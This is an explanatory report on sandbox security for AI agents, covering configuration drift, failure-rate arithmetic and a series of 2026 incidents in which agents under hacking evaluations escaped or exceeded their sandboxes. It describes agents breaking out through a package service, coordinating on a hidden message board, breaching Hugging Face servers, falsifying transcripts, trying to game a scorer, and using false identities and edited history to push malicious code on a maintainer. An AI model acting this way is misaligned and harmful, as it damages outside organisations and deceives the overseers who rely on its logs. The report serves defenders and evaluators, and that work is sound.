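Replacing containers instead of changing them prevents some drift, since anything altered inside a container disappears with it, but changes to allowlists, credentials, shared storage and the host persist. The method is also meant for programs that keep no data inside the container. It poorly suits an agent that accumulates notes and tools over weeks, and the agent's owner may be reluctant to throw the container away.

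A sandbox can become weaker even when its settings stay the same. CIS notes that an AI system's behaviour shifts with every model update. If a team tested its sandbox by having last year's model try to escape, the result is weak evidence of whether the sandbox will contain this year's model. The team should treat a new model as a change to the setup and repeat the tests. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises evaluating agents under changes in their models, tools and access.

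The directorate recommends detecting changes in the settings themselves by logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges, auditing these logs regularly, and comparing the register of approved agents with the agents running. It would also forbid agents from changing their own privileges. CoSAI wants a program to check the sandbox before each run, for example by confirming that forbidden connections fail and that the file limits hold. This catches drift sooner than a quarterly review, but only in the properties the program tests.

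### Evidence on how common these faults are

There is little public evidence on which weaknesses are common in sandbox setups. *Towards Improving Container Security* studied 59 CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws) across 11 container runtimes, the programs that start and manage containers. Researchers or attackers had published nine working demonstrations of a container escape, which together covered 13 of a subset of 28 CVEs (46%). In all nine, the flaw had exposed a host component inside the container.

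That result supports the official advice to keep host components out of containers. But the sample consists of flaws, not working sandboxes, so it can't show what share of sandboxes have a given weakness. It also dates from 2021, before coding agents were widely used. NSA and CISA write that attackers "frequently" exploit exposed control components that lack proper access controls. Both agencies see many real intrusions, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they give no figure.

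The figures about agents mostly concern harm. Anthropic reported three incidents, which CoSAI says it found by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. Many other runs may have had the same open path without an agent using it. CoSAI's list of recent cases is a selection of striking examples, so it can't give a rate either. These figures can't be used to rank the five weaknesses by frequency. A team can get a more useful number by checking its own sandboxes against the CIS benchmark and counting the failures.

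### Why small faults matter more with agents

If an agent has a chance *p* of finding a fault in a single run, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fault that an agent would find in only one run out of 100,000 has about a 76% chance of turning up in 141,006 runs. A fault that one run in a thousand would find has a 63% chance of turning up within the first thousand runs.

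Real runs aren't independent. The chance that at least one finds the fault is lower than the formula gives if every run of a model tries the same few routes, because later runs add little. It is higher if the runs share storage, because one may build on what another found. The calculation still shows why "very unlikely to be found" isn't a good reason to leave a fault unfixed at this scale.

Some protections work mainly by making an attack tedious. A person may give up after twenty failures, but an agent can keep trying within a single run until it succeeds or the harness stops it. An agent can also combine faults that look harmless separately, such as a readable password and a forgotten service that accepts it. A reviewer who rates each fault alone could mark both as low priority. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may chain tools in unexpected ways that turn minor errors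 into major ones.

A lower step limit gives an agent less time to search for weaknesses in the sandbox, although it may also cut off legitimate work. CoSAI recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when its pattern of access looks abnormal. When agents run in parallel, the breaker should count denied requests across the whole group, because each agent might make only a few attempts.

### The case for treating these as ordinary faults

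Every weakness in the table except the unknown flaws has a remedy that security teams have used for years. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks, since AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) builds on CIS's general security controls, and NIST is preparing additions to its existing control catalogue for single agents and groups of agents. CoSAI's cases lend some support to the use of existing security practices, because in most of them the agent used network access that somebody had granted or left open, without breaking out of a sandbox.

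For four of the five weaknesses, this view seems right. Taking away a privilege or installing an update works just as well against an agent as against a human intruder. Agents mainly change how quickly and thoroughly a team has to do these things. NIST's request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions newer measures alongside least privilege, such as ranking the instructions a model receives by how far it should trust them. Those measures affect what the model tries to do but don't repair a badly configured container.

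The six agencies consider agents harder to secure than traditional systems, partly because the security tools and standards for them are immature. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. A team that followed this advice would keep customer records and production passwords away from its agent even after fixing every fault it could find.

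## What failed in the incidents of 2026

Organisations that measure how well AI models can hack have to give their agents offensive tasks. They usually switch off the filters that would block such work in a released product, to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox then has to protect everyone outside the test. From July 2026 onwards, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents under test had used the real internet in ways nobody intended.

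OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, Anthropic's used an open path, and AISI's misused permitted internet access, though some press reports treated these cases as one kind of accident. The failures call for different repairs. A stronger sandbox mechanism would not have helped AISI, and a careful check of the settings would not have revealed the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents found.

### The boundary at OpenAI

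OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. In ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, the agents had no direct connection to the internet. They could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own machines. OpenAI says it intended this to let agents install what they needed while reducing their contact with outside servers.

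The design depended on agents using the package service only to fetch packages. But the service could connect to the internet, so a flaw in it could give the agents internet access through the service.

OpenAI also wrongly assumed that agents in separate containers could not affect each other. The agents shared the package service and, until early July, a single credential for it, and they began leaving messages there for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could post messages with only the permissions it needed to install a package.

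### Eight weeks of warnings

The first known message dates from 12 May 2026, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone could supply a file that its task required and its sandbox blocked. OpenAI then had several chances to notice that the boundary was failing:

- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of disallowed internet access.
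- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** The service had failed the night before under the agents' heavy use. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.
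- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations with a rebuilt service.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool reported unusual requests involving the service's access rights. This alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, on 20 July, to begin shutting off the environment's outside connections.

People or tools noticed something wrong on each of the first three dates, so detection was only part of the problem. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff identified it again on 27 June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know in early July how significant it was. The agents had gained administrator control on 26 June, the day before the alert, and kept it until OpenAI took the service offline nine days later.

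On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI addressed the faults that responders had found. It removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service, restricted the requests that agents could send and told JFrog about the flaw. But the agents still shared the service as a link to the outside, and they would attack it again when the same evaluation restarted. On 8 July, a day after the restart, agents reached the internet through a different flaw that nobody had known about. They also started a new message board that used folder names instead of file contents.

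Removing the service before the restart would have closed the route the agents took. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a response sooner.

The containers also failed. On 9 July, two agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One of them then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It reached the internet through the package service instead, a route those controls did not cover.

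### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material about their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a test application that another company's customer had left open to the public, and used someone else's account at a third company to store stolen credentials and tools. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

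Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies did not find out until 20 July that they had been investigating the same credentials. That was 12 days after the July breakout and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service.

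On 19 July, agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. They exploited a publicly known kernel flaw in a machine that ran the package service, then gained control of a whole cluster. In a separate run the same day, agents driven by a different model regained administrator rights over the service using secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of it that anyone inside could read. A security team would recognise both faults, the unpatched kernel and the incomplete clean-up, from ordinary break-ins.

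### What METR and Redwood found

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the agents made progress that none could have made alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own task to gather information for the others.

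Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. They soon worked out how to generate the secret strings that would prove success, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents feared, so the agents could have cheated without leaving the sandbox.

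The investigators also found that agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale. An operator who reads only the harness's record of an agent's commands could therefore miss what actually ran. The operator can check that record against the ones the host and the network keep independently.

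Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so numerous and long, they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for who saw which warning in May and June and why nobody stopped the tests.

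### OpenAI's new design

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, required every workload in the affected environment to run in a small virtual machine, and at first denied all outbound network traffic. It also cut off the package service and later removed it from the environment. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model that had driven most of the attack.

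The longer-term design assumes that an agent may take over any single part. According to OpenAI, high-risk code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two layers of network isolation. One layer belongs to the sandbox and the other to the cluster of machines around it, so an agent that gets past the first is still restricted by the second. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, although some of it can use a cached internet service. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach.

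OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly, and is working towards doing this continuously. This should catch drift sooner and may find unknown flaws before an agent in an evaluation does.

On 27 June, the run continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It is also building tools that can stop a whole type of evaluation across the company, and it has extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This was a test on a known incident, so it is only moderate evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one early.

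### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own tests. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. By the next day, it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

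All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, a start-up that tests AI models for their developers. The machines were meant to have no internet access, and the prompt told Claude they had none, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected. Each run relied on the environment being isolated, and neither company had checked the isolation carefully enough to find the connection.

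The three incidents did different kinds of damage:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to enter more of that company's infrastructure.
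- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the open path went unnoticed for about three months. No alarm revealed it, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic might not have looked until much later if another company had not publicly reported a failure of its own.

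### The fourth incident

Anthropic's first review missed an incident because the AI agent it used to search for runs that might have had internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in an environment from the same partner. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access to a third party's system, altered settings and read personal information. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs and meant that the path to the internet had been open for about seven months before anyone learned of its consequences.

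Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that this second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring about large failures, but Claude can share the blind spots of the model whose transcripts it reviews.

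Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had repeatedly stated that it believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that claim about Claude's beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and partly to recklessness. The models still got out through an open path, and Anthropic says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

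### Anthropic's repairs

In its August account of the repairs, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused its partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Before resuming its own tests, it added a program that detects attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and unexpected internet access. The program blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and had unreleased models try to break out of its virtual machines so it could fix the weaknesses they found.

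A review of recent internal evaluations found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's own sandbox to reach something forbidden outside. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company's own environments therefore had the same type of fault, with milder results.

Partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to follow a set of rules. They should seal the sandbox and verify it before every evaluation. They should first ask the model under test to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that each challenge can be solved, and monitor runs as they happen. Where a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to decide whether they can reliably detect and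 stop a run that goes out of scope.

Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Its new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written insistence that it was in a simulation led them to the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI's expanded monitoring reviews agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so it may have the same problem. A rule that blocks connections to the internet avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

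METR is investigating all four incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to transcripts and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

### Meta and OpenAI in Irregular's environment

Other Irregular customers were also affected. In August, Meta disclosed a case in Irregular's environment, and an Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that it was exactly the same issue Anthropic had disclosed the week before. OpenAI also reported that a misconfiguration in that environment had let its agents reach the public internet, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* (2026). This was separate from the Hugging Face incident, which took place in an environment OpenAI ran itself.

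These cases, like Anthropic's, involved open paths. They show that one supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once. Each developer might reasonably have expected a specialist firm to seal its machines, but could have found the fault by trying a forbidden connection from inside before the first run. Irregular says it is working to improve security in its agent evaluations.

### Permitted access at AISI

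In late July, AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking skills. It ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

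No agent broke out of its virtual machine or tried to attack AISI's own systems. The failure was in AISI's assumption that an agent with an internet connection would use it only for the task. AISI had accepted the risk of other uses with earlier models, and now says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It also gave the agents no instructions against deceiving people or acting against outsiders, because these had not seemed necessary.

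In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, hoping that they or their coding tools would run its code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Separate virtual machines could not prevent this contact because it happened through an outside site.

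The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, which one agent was using to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour of the alert AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. This response was much faster than in the other cases, but the detection was lucky because traffic through an anonymity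 network stands out. An agent that had used only ordinary web connections might have continued for longer.

AISI is now building finer network controls into its simulated networks, like the controls it already used in its other evaluations. Testers will have to justify internet access each time. AISI is also introducing checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

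### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October, Anthropic published further cases from evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

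The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September. Most of them look like permitted access, since an agent that can submit a form on a live website has a working connection to that site. The link shortener cases are different because the agent used transitive access through an outside service to get around a limit on its own tool.

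Claude also worked around restrictions on other people's websites. An agent can do this while staying within its own sandbox, so the operator's sandbox works as configured and the website's owner still suffers an intrusion. How such an incident is labelled therefore depends on whose boundary is meant. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the permission instead of relying on the model to use it well.

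### The three main cases compared

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Escape | Open path | Permitted access |
| Intended boundary | No direct internet access, and packages only through an internal service | No internet access | Virtual machines around the agents, with the internet open |
| Assumption that failed | The package service could not become a way out | The partner's environment was sealed | Agents would use the internet only for the task |
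| Time to detection | A team saw disallowed access around 26 May, but the shutdown came on 20 July | About three months for the earliest case found in July, and seven for the January case | Up to three days, then about an hour to contain |
| What revealed it | Several internal alerts, and finally a match with Hugging Face's evidence | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | General security monitoring |
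| Harm | Code run on 41 production servers, credentials and private code taken | Break-ins at several organisations, personal data read, records deleted | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code, with no resulting harm found |
| Main changes | Virtual machines, two network layers, no package service, continuous testing | Verified isolation, live blocking, rules for partners | Justified and narrower internet access, live monitoring |

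Tasks that were impossible, or that the agent believed were impossible, contributed to all three cases. OpenAI's agents were asked to exploit flaws that could not be exploited. Several of Anthropic's could not reach their simulated targets and found real ones. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some of AISI's agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. Still, checking that a task can be solved takes little effort and removes one reason for an agent to start testing the boundary.

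Anthropic's rate of six runs in 141,006 (about one in 23,500) and AISI's rate of 10 in 122 (about one in 12) can't be used to compare how dangerous the agents were. All of AISI's agents had internet access, whereas Anthropic's total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained access, and many of those may have had no working connection. AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted only actual break-ins. Anthropic's count also depended on where it looked, since the fourth incident came from transcripts outside the original 141,006.

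OpenAI's figures fit neither calculation. The ExploitGym tests launched tens of thousands of agents, but the 700 that attacked Hugging Face had encouraged and helped one another, so they did not decide independently.

Comparing the models within AISI's test is somewhat fairer, because they faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, however, since some agents reused what others had left online. With so few runs, the percentages are a poor guide to how either model behaves elsewhere.

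### The claim that every case was a misconfiguration

The largest incident, at Hugging Face, began in OpenAI's own environment, and AISI's took place on AISI's platform, so ITPro was wrong to report that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's test environment. ITPro also described agents as having escaped from Irregular's environment, which is wrong because the connection there was already open.

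Wired found several security experts who blamed the Hugging Face incident on human error in basic security practice, according to The Decoder. They have a good case, because OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, ran a kernel with a published flaw, let a suspicious run continue and restarted the evaluation with the package service still in place. The agents also didn't need to exploit a flaw for everything they did. They built their first message board by misusing credentials that OpenAI had given them.

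But human error is a much broader category than misconfiguration. A misconfiguration can be found by comparing the actual settings with the intended ones. That comparison would have exposed the way out at Irregular, where the machines were meant to have no internet access but had it. It would have found nothing wrong with the open connection at AISI, which was intended. At OpenAI, the unknown flaws in the package service would have remained even if every setting had been as intended. A team that responded to these incidents only by checking its settings would be protected against a repeat of Anthropic's incident at Irregular, but not of the other two.

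## Why a testing team without security training may leave gaps

A settings check would have exposed the open connection at Irregular, but somebody first has to think of making it. The people who build tests for AI agents may be excellent machine-learning researchers who have never defended a system against an attacker. The argument that their sandboxes will have gaps runs as follows:

- A functional test shows that a system's intended uses work.
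- Security is a claim about every unintended use.
- To find unintended uses, people need a threat model, knowledge of past failures and practice in attacking their own designs.
- A team without these will tend to miss some unintended uses.

A package mirror can work and still be insecure. When an agent installs a package from it, the team learns that installation works. But even a thousand successful installations are no evidence of whether an agent could also use the mirror to fetch a web page, leave a message for another agent or store a stolen file.

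The argument depends most on the claim that finding such uses takes special preparation. A team with a threat model has written down that the agent itself may attack, so it has a reason to examine the mirror. Someone who knows about past confused deputy attacks will ask early what the mirror can reach. People who have practised attacking systems also learn to combine faults, such as a mirror that accepts uploads and a second agent that reads them.

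*Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of 12 security professionals, gives this claim some support. One interviewee often recognised systems from capture-the-flag contests, in which people practise breaking into prepared machines. Another described choosing whichever attack would be most cost-effective for the attacker. Such skills come from experience, and a newcomer would struggle to learn them from a product's manual.

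The interviews also suggest that professional testers can miss some flaws. The interviewees distinguished searching for known weaknesses, such as a badly configured account system, from hunting for new ones. The paper concludes that testers who scan a company's internal network won't spend days feeding malformed input to a standard server, hoping to find an unknown flaw. That makes sense if the expected attacker is a person who would also look for something easier. An agent can spend those days, so a professional who plans for a human attacker could miss the sort of flaw that OpenAI's agents found in the package service.

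### One setup, two reviews

Suppose a machine-learning team wants to measure how well a new model repairs software. Each agent works in a container on a company server. The agent writes its results to a folder shared with the host, installs packages from a mirror on the company's network, and uses a cloud key to upload large files to the company's online storage. The container has no direct route to the internet.

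Before starting, a capable team would confirm that the container runs reliably, packages install, results arrive in the shared folder and uploads succeed. It would try to open an outside website from the container and see the attempt fail. It would also limit memory and spending, save the transcripts, read some of them for signs of cheating and make sure every task has a solution.

Checking that test tasks have solutions contributes to security, but a security professional might not think to do it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. People who know a test well are best placed to find and remove such tasks.

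A security professional would add the following:

| Addition | What the professional does | What it might reveal in this setup |
|---|---|---|
| Asset list | Writes down everything valuable that the agent could reach or damage, including other people's systems | The shared folder also holds the answers to the test |
| Network tests from inside | Tries every route out of the container, not just a website | The website is blocked, but the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet |
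| Key scope | Tries actions that the key should not allow | The key can read other projects' files and start new cloud machines |
| Patch ownership | Finds a named person and a deadline for updating each component | One team updates the image, another updates the server, and nobody updates the mirror |
| Logs outside the sandbox | Checks that the agent cannot write to the records of its own actions | The harness saves its transcripts in the shared folder |
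| A way to stop all runs | Rehearses a complete stop | Stopping the containers leaves the key valid and any new cloud machines running |
| Independent review | Brings in someone who did not build the setup and who can delay the start | The builders took "no direct route" to mean "no internet" |

Most of these checks are easy once they are on a list. For example, any engineer can test whether an access key works on a project it shouldn't. A security professional mainly contributes the list and a sense of which findings matter in combination. A key that can start cloud machines looks like a minor administrative oversight, but the agent could use it to start a computer outside the sandbox with its own internet connection.

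The machine-learning team's website test was sensible, but it tried only one route to one destination. Other routes include the mirror, the storage service, name lookups, other containers and the host. The tester should write down the expected result for each route beforehand, then try it from a container started exactly as the real ones are. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that would have helped it find its July problem sooner.

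The asset list should include the monitoring system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets on the company's systems, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool. A team that keeps its logs out of the sandbox may still leave the logging system's credentials where an agent can get them.

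### What 300 clean runs show

The team might feel that its experience is enough, perhaps after running the agent 300 times without a sandbox failure. If the runs are independent, are a random sample of future runs and all have the same probability *p* of a failure, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time. For 300 runs, (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides 3 by the number of clean runs and gives nearly the same answer.

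A 1% bound on the failure rate still allows many failures in a large programme. At that rate, 140,000 runs, about as many as Anthropic first reviewed, would produce 1,400 failures. The test will also probably miss much rarer faults that still matter. If a fault appears once in 20,000 runs, the chance that 300 runs miss it is (1 − 1/20,000)³⁰⁰, or 98.5%. In 140,000 runs, the same fault would appear about seven times on average, and the chance of it never appearing is less than one in a thousand.

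The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the team adds clean runs. The team would need about 60,000 clean runs to put the bound at one failure in 20,000. Lowering it to one expected failure in the whole programme of 140,000 runs would take about 420,000 clean runs, three times as many as the programme contains.

Testing the boundary directly takes far less effort than watching how agents behave, because an agent's behavior reveals a fault only if the agent happens to use it. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs, so a tester who waited for an agent to misbehave could have waited a long time. By trying to connect to the internet from one of the affected machines, the tester would have found the open path on the first attempt.

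The same arithmetic applies to reviewing transcripts afterwards. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it mostly ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. It doesn't give the sample size. If a company reviewed a random 1% of transcripts, it would have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of six affected runs.

### Why a searching agent makes the bound unsafe

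Even the 1% bound holds only if future runs resemble the test runs. This is a fair assumption for random faults, such as disk failures. But an agent's chance of finding a way out depends on how hard it searches for one, which depends on its task, the time it has and its underlying model.

Suppose that agents never try to escape their sandbox while their task is going well, but that half of those given an impossible task try and succeed. The team tests 300 working tasks and sees no escapes. If 10% of the tasks in the full programme are impossible, agents will escape in 5% of all runs. That is 7,000 escapes in 140,000 runs, five times what the bound seemed to allow. The team calculated the bound correctly, but its sample included none of the impossible tasks that lead to escapes.

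A share of 10% is plausible. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and tasks open to cheating.

The length of the tests also matters. According to Anthropic, the runs in which Claude broke into real systems involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Three hundred half-hour tests total 150 hours, less than five 34-hour runs. An agent may also spend its first hours on the intended solution and look for another way only when that fails, in which case short tests would miss the search.

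A clean record with one model is also poor evidence about another. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A team can't count on newer models doing better, and a model that attempts harmful actions less often may still be more skilful at them.

The team could make better use of 300 runs by telling the agent to look for a way out, under supervision and inside a second sandbox, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. These runs would test the behaviour the team is worried about. Even if the agent never escaped, the team would have tested only the routes that this model tried in the time it had.

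### How developers handle security nobody asked for

Experiments on password storage give some idea of how people without security training behave. A website should store the result of a one-way calculation on each password instead of the readable text, so that a thief who copies the database can't easily recover the passwords. Users can log in either way, so a functional test passes for both versions. The task is a fair parallel to a sandbox because a sandbox also looks the same from the outside whether or not it is secure.

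In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to complete the registration feature of a social network. The researchers told half the students that the study was about the usability of some programming tools, and explicitly told the other half to store the passwords securely (Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*). All the students without that instruction stored the passwords as readable text.

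*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Of the 20 without the instruction, 2 attempted a secure solution, compared with 14 of the 20 who had it. Students might behave differently from professional developers, so *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea in a field study with freelance developers. Again, significantly fewer produced a secure solution without the instruction.

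In an online experiment by Acar and colleagues, 145 of 307 GitHub users (47%) failed to store user credentials securely. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) cite that result and update the password experiments in *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*. They randomly assigned 21 students and, in a separate study, 80 freelancers to one of four conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store passwords securely, or both instructions.

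Many participants used AI assistants without being asked, but often neglected security unless the instructions mentioned it. Freelancers who were told to consider security wrote significantly more secure code. Also telling them to use AI didn't weaken that effect, and freelancers who used AI while focusing on security scored higher than those who used no AI. A capable assistant evidently helps most when it or its user has been told to consider security.

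Apart from the one by Acar and colleagues, these experiments varied the instructions, not the training. One sentence in the instructions changed what many participants did, so those participants must have known how to store a password safely or been able to find out. This suggests that giving a sandbox team a written security requirement could close part of the gap without training.

But the requirement would probably have less effect on a sandbox than on a password database. Six of the 20 instructed students in the 2018 experiment didn't attempt a secure solution, even though the instruction specified what to protect and standard code for the job was available. A team told to "make the sandbox secure" must first work out that the mirror, the cloud key and the transcripts all need attention. An instruction that listed them would help more, but whoever wrote it would need to know that they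 should be on the list.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare trained and untrained teams building sandboxes for AI agents. Claims about how much security training would help therefore rest on reasoning and on evidence from related tasks.

The closest work is *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025), by its own account the only usability study of how developers use sandboxing mechanisms to secure their code. Seven developers were asked to restrict a program with seccomp, the Linux feature that filters system calls. Each approached the task differently and arrived at a different solution. They had to decide which parts of the program to restrict, what to permit and why, without guidance from seccomp itself.

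All seven participants had used seccomp before, so the study has no untrained group to compare them with. Still, their solutions differed, which counts against a simple division between experts who know the right answer and novices who don't. The solutions may all be adequate, but a company that hires one experienced person gets a design that another experienced person might well question.

A useful experiment would give many teams the same setup with a known set of faults and count how many each team fixes. It would have to vary training separately from time, written requirements and the authority to delay a launch. Otherwise, a trained team might do better only because its manager allowed an extra week for security.

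### The specialists who also missed things

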